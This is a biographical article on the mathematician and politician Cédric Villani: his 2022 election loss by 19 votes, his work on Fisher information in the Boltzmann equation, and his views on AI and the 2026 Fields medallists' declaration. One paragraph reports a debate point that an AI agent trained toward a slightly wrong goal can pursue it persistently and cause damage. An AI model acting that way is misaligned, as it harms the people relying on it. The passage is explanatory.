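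### Principle or disappointment

At the February 2020 press meeting, Villani denied any "rupture" with Macron and said he remained loyal to LREM's principles and promises, although he disagreed with the president on policy. EDS said it had formed in response to the climate crisis, the collapse of biodiversity and mass unemployment.

Less generous observers saw him as a disappointed candidate. The agency report of January 2020 noted that he had been open about his anger at being passed over, and that he had modelled his campaign on Macron's 2017 victory as an outsider. The hecklers in the Assembly saw the new group as simply a rebellion.

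The order of events supports the critics' account of why Villani broke with the party. Delphine Bagarry, another founder of EDS, had left LREM's group in March 2020 because the government used article 49.3 of the constitution to push its pension reform through without a vote. Villani was still in the group then, although the party had already expelled him over Paris. But ambition does not explain his interest in ecology, which went back at least to his AI mission. He lost his place in the party because of the quarrel over Paris, and his environmental views help explain where he went next. Joining NUPES in 2022 was a bigger step than joining EDS, because it meant trying to replace the majority he had entered Parliament with.

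### Nineteen votes

Villani stood again in Essonne's 5th constituency in June 2022, this time for NUPES. His main opponent was Paul Midy, the candidate of Macron's alliance. Villani led the first round on 12 June by almost 3,000 votes:

| Candidate | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Cédric Villani (NUPES) | 14,830 (38.20%) | 18,668 (49.97%) |
| Paul Midy (Ensemble) | 11,849 (30.53%) | 18,687 (50.03%) |
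| Michel Bournat (Les Républicains) | 6,222 (16.03%) | – |

On 19 June Midy won by 19 votes. He had gained 6,838 votes between the rounds, and Villani had gained 3,838. Turnout hardly changed, so Midy's gains probably came largely from Bournat's voters. The constituency had been close before, when the right won it by 118 votes in 1997 and by 200 in 2007.

Nilo Schwencke, a voter in the constituency, asked the constitutional court to annul the election. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2022-5824 AN du 2 décembre 2022* (2022) sets out his two complaints. Voters in France sign a register when they cast their ballot, and Schwencke argued that 80 signatures, four times the margin of victory, differed suspiciously between the two rounds. The judges compared the registers and found significant differences in only nine cases. One came from a proxy vote in the first round, and another from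 a married woman who had signed with two different surnames. The other seven voters confirmed that they had voted in person both times.

Schwencke also said officials had wrongly rejected four ballots for Villani. The court did not decide whether this was true, because four more votes would still have left Midy 15 ahead. It dismissed the case, and Midy kept the seat.

### Local office and after

Villani still sat on the council of the 14th arrondissement, where he had applied his scientific interests to local problems. In September 2020 he told his colleagues that the rat was a subtle and even exciting subject (Villani, 2020, *Question orale de Monsieur Villani soumise au conseil d’arrondissement du 14e*). He said that rats were indispensable to the sewers and that they always came above ground because of a fault, such as a badly sealed pipe or accessible rubbish. At the same session he questioned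 the traffic study behind an experiment reserving part of the rue d'Alésia for buses and bicycles. He was present the following year, according to minutes published by the Mairie du 14e arrondissement (2021). He seems to have kept the seat until at least autumn 2025, because a short biography by Claustres in *L’IA aidera les humains à réparer la planète* lists it alongside his teaching in Rennes, which began in September 2025.

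Villani did not try to win back his constituency when Macron called an early election in 2024. The left chose Pierre Larrouturou, who won 48.26% of the vote and lost to Midy. Villani led none of the nine lists in the 14th arrondissement at the municipal elections of March 2026 (Sortiraparis, *Paris 2026 Local Elections*, 2026). He was not among the 33 members recorded when the new council met on 12 May (Mairie du 14e arrondissement, 2026).

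## Return to research and public statements on AI since 2022

Villani returned to research less than three months after losing his seat. IHES (2022) announced that on 1 September he would join the institute, a research centre in Bures-sur-Yvette, south-west of Paris. He took up a chair in analysis that the IHES shares with the University of Lyon, and divided his time between Bures and Université Claude Bernard Lyon 1. Since September 2025 he has also taught in Rennes.

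### Fisher information and the Boltzmann equation

The main result of this period dates from September 2024. Imbert, Silvestre and Villani (2024), in *On the Monotonicity of the Fisher Information for the Boltzmann Equation*, studied a gas that is the same at every point in space, so that only the distribution of velocities, f(v), changes with time. They showed that collisions never increase its Fisher information, which is

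i(f) = ∫ |∇f|² / f dv

The slope ∇f is large where the density changes sharply with velocity, so a distribution with narrow peaks has high Fisher information. In three dimensions, a bell curve with standard deviation σ in each direction has Fisher information 3/σ². If the molecules form two opposing beams, each with an average speed of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction, the beams hardly overlap and the Fisher information is 3/0.01 = 300. Collisions eventually merge them into a single bell curve with the same energy, for which σ² is about 0.34 and the Fisher information about 9. The final value must be lower because the bell curve has the least Fisher information of all distributions with the same energy and no overall motion, but the theorem also rules out any increase along the way.

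Torsten Carleman began the mathematical study of this equation in the 1930s, with molecules that behave like hard balls. Later researchers showed that solutions stay smooth for most other interactions. The main exception was a force that falls off with distance as 1/r^q, with q between 2 and 3. Molecules with nearly equal velocities then affect one another so strongly that nobody could exclude a blow-up, in which the density at some velocity becomes infinite after a finite time. Villani had worked on this case early in his career and obtained only weak solutions, which satisfy the equation only on average.

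Fisher information equals four times the integral of |∇√f|², so a bound on it also bounds ∫ f³ dv, by Sobolev's inequality, which limits the size of a function in terms of its slope. Since the Fisher information never rises, that integral stays bounded for all time, and earlier work had shown that such a bound keeps the solution smooth. The argument requires the starting distribution to be bounded and to fall off fast enough at high speeds.

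To prove the theorem, Imbert and his co-authors looked at pairs of molecules. A collision preserves the pair's total momentum and energy, so their relative velocity keeps its length and only changes direction, like a point moving on a sphere. Spreading over the sphere smooths the distribution. But if the collision rate depends strongly on relative speed, collisions can also create new sharp differences. Imbert and colleagues proved that the smoothing wins whenever

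r·|α′(r)| / α(r) ≤ 2√Λ

Here α(r) describes how the collision rate depends on relative speed, and Λ measures how effectively collisions smooth a function on the sphere. For the forces above, α(r) = r^γ with γ = (q − 5)/(q − 1), and the left side is |γ|. In three dimensions Λ is at least 1 for every kind of collision, so the condition holds up to |γ| = 2, which corresponds to q = 7/3. As q falls from 7/3 towards 2, |γ| rises towards 3 and this general bound is too weak. For these most singular forces, the theorem rests partly on numerical evidence. A computer check showed that their collisions closely resemble a family for which Λ is at least 3. The two agreed to within a ratio of 0.9, which gives Λ ≥ 2.7 and allows |γ| up to about 3.29.

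The main ideas came from a 2023 proof by Nestor Guillen and Luis Silvestre that Fisher information decreases for the Landau equation, which replaces Boltzmann's for electrically charged particles (q = 2), and that its solutions never blow up. Boltzmann's collisions make velocities jump rather than diffuse gradually as in the Landau equation, and estimating Λ for these jumps was the hardest part of the new work. The new theorem does not cover gases that vary from place to place.

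### Statements on AI up to July 2026

Villani remained a public voice on AI after his 2018 report. In September 2023 he visited CINES, a computing centre in Montpellier, for a citizens' convention on AI that the metropolitan authority was organising. LIRMM's *Cédric Villani visits CINES* (2023) explains that a specialist was to select a representative group of about forty citizens. From November to February they took lessons, questioned experts and wrote an opinion for the area's elected councillors. Convention citoyenne de Montpellier's *Quelle intelligence artificielle au service des habitants et du territoire ?* (2024) introduces Villani as a world-famous expert. The citizens wrote the convention's recommendations themselves, unlike those of Villani's 2018 mission.

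In 2024 Villani debated AI with the philosopher Gaspard Koenig. According to a profile by ActuIA, a French trade publication, Villani called AI a fascinating subject but thought global inequality and the ecological crisis were more pressing.

He gave a fuller account in an interview with CDScope, the magazine of the French public financial institution Caisse des Dépôts, probably between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Villani described ChatGPT as a sophisticated mathematical formula without consciousness or will. The first danger he named was that people would use AI to enslave others, for example through surveillance. He also warned that people could become enslaved to a tool they could not do without, and that the tool might then fall into the hands of a few owners or of hackers. But he considered loss of motivation the most immediate risk. He said that experts who told young people to stop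 studying were encouraging them not to develop their brains, and that people who think less are easier to manipulate.

Villani had become more pessimistic about ecology since his 2018 report, and called AI's environmental impact "calamitous", partly because AI served polluting industries and drew investment away from green projects. He still thought AI could help repair the planet if people really wanted it to.

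He pointed out that earlier struggles to control markets had led to antitrust laws. He believed the American authorities were not regulating AI in the same way because they wanted world domination and were fighting an economic war with China. He wanted European countries to cooperate and adopt an active industrial policy. He added that AI was transforming war and would give people more powerful weapons.

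Villani treated talk of extinction as publicity. He said that people chasing billions claimed one day that AI would destroy humanity and the next that it would turn us into gods. Their financial motive is a reason to distrust them, but it is little evidence of how large the risk is, and people with no product to sell have raised it too. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the danger. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) argued that mathematicians could see, independently of the companies, how worrying the speed of development was.

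Villani has also proposed a more demanding test for serious risks, without mentioning AI. In IRIS's *The central role of the scientist is that of a sentinel* (2026), he recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi at first refused to experiment on uranium fission because he gave a chain reaction only a 10% chance. His colleagues protested that 10% was enormous when the result might be an absolute weapon. Villani concludes that the precautionary principle, which the French constitution applies only to environmental damage, should cover "all serious issues" and lead to proportionate measures. By that standard, the probability and scale of the harm matter more than the motives of technology executives.

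In July 2026 the magazine Regards published *L'IA rend fou*, a debate between Villani and Loucas Pillaud-Vivien, a younger mathematician who also works on AI. Partly as a joke, Villani added a condition to the working definition of AI from his 2018 mission, that people call a technique AI only if it attracts buzz. Unlike the older definition, this accounts for why people stop calling some techniques AI while continuing to use them. Villani concluded that AI is as much a political and social object as a technical one.

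He accepted that language models had transformed programming. They impressed even very experienced programmers and allowed less skilled ones to write software that had previously been too complex for them. However, he doubted that companies saved time overall, because they still had to debug the code and check that it did what they wanted. He quoted the economist Robert Solow's remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. AI might also set off an arms race in which everybody spends more without gaining an advantage. In cybersecurity, for example, it strengthens both attack and defence.

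His last worry in the debate was losing the pleasure of understanding. He said that solving a problem is a deep human joy as well as productive work, and that a civilisation that automated even the pleasure of thinking would be strange.

### The claim that a program is only a formula

In the same debate Villani objected to the word "think" for these systems. A program, he said, "wants nothing, seeks nothing, desires nothing". The word "formula" accurately describes a language model on its own. The model is a fixed function that takes in text and returns probabilities for what comes next, and it does nothing between questions. Villani's wording also keeps attention on the people who build and sell the function. He still lists dangers, most of which come from what people do with it.

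A system can also cause harm that nobody intended. Pillaud-Vivien described AI agents, in which software carries out a model's output as commands on a computer, such as starting tasks or changing files, then feeds the result back to the model and prompts it for the next command. Such a system can try another route when the first one fails, and keep going until it reaches a goal. AlphaGo had no desires either, but its opponents had to play as if it wanted to win. If developers train an agent towards a slightly wrong goal, it can do damage even without desires, and the extent depends on its abilities and what it has access to.

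The argument also needs a premise that distinguishes programs from brains. If being a formula proves that a program wants nothing, then nothing that follows mathematical laws can want anything, and most scientists assume that the brain follows them too. Villani told CDScope that people differ from programs because they draw on experience and sensations, and because they exist whether or not anyone asks them a question. The second difference applies less well to an agent that works for hours after a single instruction than to a chatbot, though such an agent doesn't weaken the first.

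### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions, much the same question that Villani and his co-authors had settled for a uniform gas. Three days later, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration on AI in mathematics. Villani signed it, as did his doctoral supervisor, Lions, and his former student Figalli. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, called that week perhaps the most consequential in the history of mathematics.

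In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) explains that the text grew out of a week of discussions and that the signatories put speed before wider consultation. They accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but they object to companies using such problems as a benchmark, which they consider harmful to mathematics.

The medallists' argument depends on the claim that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of mathematics, which is understanding. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, declined to sign their letter mainly because of this claim. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want to understand, and solve problems as a means to that end, to those who want to solve problems and seek understanding because it helps. He feels close to the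 second group and did not want to tell them that their temperament was wrong. He agreed that mathematics faces a crisis and worried about the community becoming bitterly divided.

The signatories then argue that AI separates solutions from understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying until they could teach them to students. Machines can now supply the answer without this process, and the medallists fear that mass-produced "true/false" statements will "destroy fertile ground". They also choose problems to develop their students' skills, which an answer from a machine does not do.

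Gowers supports the medallists on this point with a story from his childhood. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes and began by looking at the gaps between them. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, which increase by 6 each time. He found that the same procedure also ends in a constant for all higher powers. He did not prove the theorem, but the attempt later helped him understand polynomials better. A mathematician who cares mainly about solving problems also needs this kind of training, so the medallists could have made their case without ranking understanding above everything else.

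Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding but predicted that the objections would "not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that the standard of understanding has always changed, from geometric constructions to computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they have not studied in detail, so he sees formally verified machine proofs as an addition to their tools. This is a strong reply to the idea that a result nobody fully understands has no place in mathematics, but it does not explain how students will come to understand enough to choose what to build on.

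Timothy Nguyen also compares hard problems to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge and is now routine with GPS. He says nobody mourns the lost skill. But navigators wanted to know where they were, and they can still find that out with GPS. The comparison works for an engineer who needs to know whether a theorem is true, but it assumes that the answer is what matters most, which the medallists dispute.

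In the declaration, the signatories write that AI companies often rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or citing earlier work, which raises questions of attribution and plagiarism. They add that ideas from AI need willing mathematicians to develop them. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose reply appeared alongside Timothy Nguyen's, found the complaint about misaligned goals obvious. Companies have commercial aims, he wrote, and expecting anything else made mathematicians look "incredibly naïve". He also pointed out that universities had rewarded the production of papers for decades, and thought the medallists had wasted a chance to demand changes to that system.

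Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes in *If math is more than proof* that original and compelling "motivated explanations" receive the academic credit that new proofs have traditionally earned. If the mathematical community values understanding most, as the medallists say, it should be able to reward understanding directly.

The medallists end by saying that their concern also applies to other scientific and creative professions, and that the outcome is largely up to the people who control the technology. They call for urgent action but propose no specific measures. More than 7,000 people had signed by 18 September. The text does not discuss human extinction, so Villani's signature does not indicate his view of that risk.

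### Admiration and alarm in autumn 2026

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model that was not available to the public. Lausson (2026), in *Si un humain avait fait ça, ce serait la médaille Fields*, gave most prominence to an advance on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Villani discussed the results on France Inter radio and spoke of a historic turning point for mathematics. The headline of 20 Minutes' *IA : « Le moment le plus important de l'histoire » des maths ?* (2026) describes him as amazed by OpenAI's performance.

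By the end of the month, Villani was warning that AI could replace mathematicians, in an interview with Rebecca Fitoussi for Public Sénat, the French Senate's television channel. Dufeigneux (2026), in *IA : les mathématiciens ont été « naïfs » regrette aujourd’hui Cedric Villani*, reports that he regretted that mathematicians had been "naïfs" (naive), the word Doğan had used in September. According to Public Sénat's programme summary, *Cédric Villani, le poète de la mathématique*, he once believed that politicians mainly needed better scientific information to make good decisions, but now puts courage first.

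His admiration in October is consistent with the declaration. The signatories had written that AI could solve major problems and might speed up genuine understanding, and calling a turning point historic does not mean welcoming it. The two positions are harder to reconcile on the value of the results. If solutions are only a proxy for understanding, hundreds of them that few people have yet absorbed add little to mathematics at first, however impressive they are. Publishing 722 manuscripts at once also looks like the mass production that the medallists had warned about less than four weeks earlier. The positions fit together best if Villani meant a turning point for mathematicians and their work, and his later warning about replacement is consistent with that reading.
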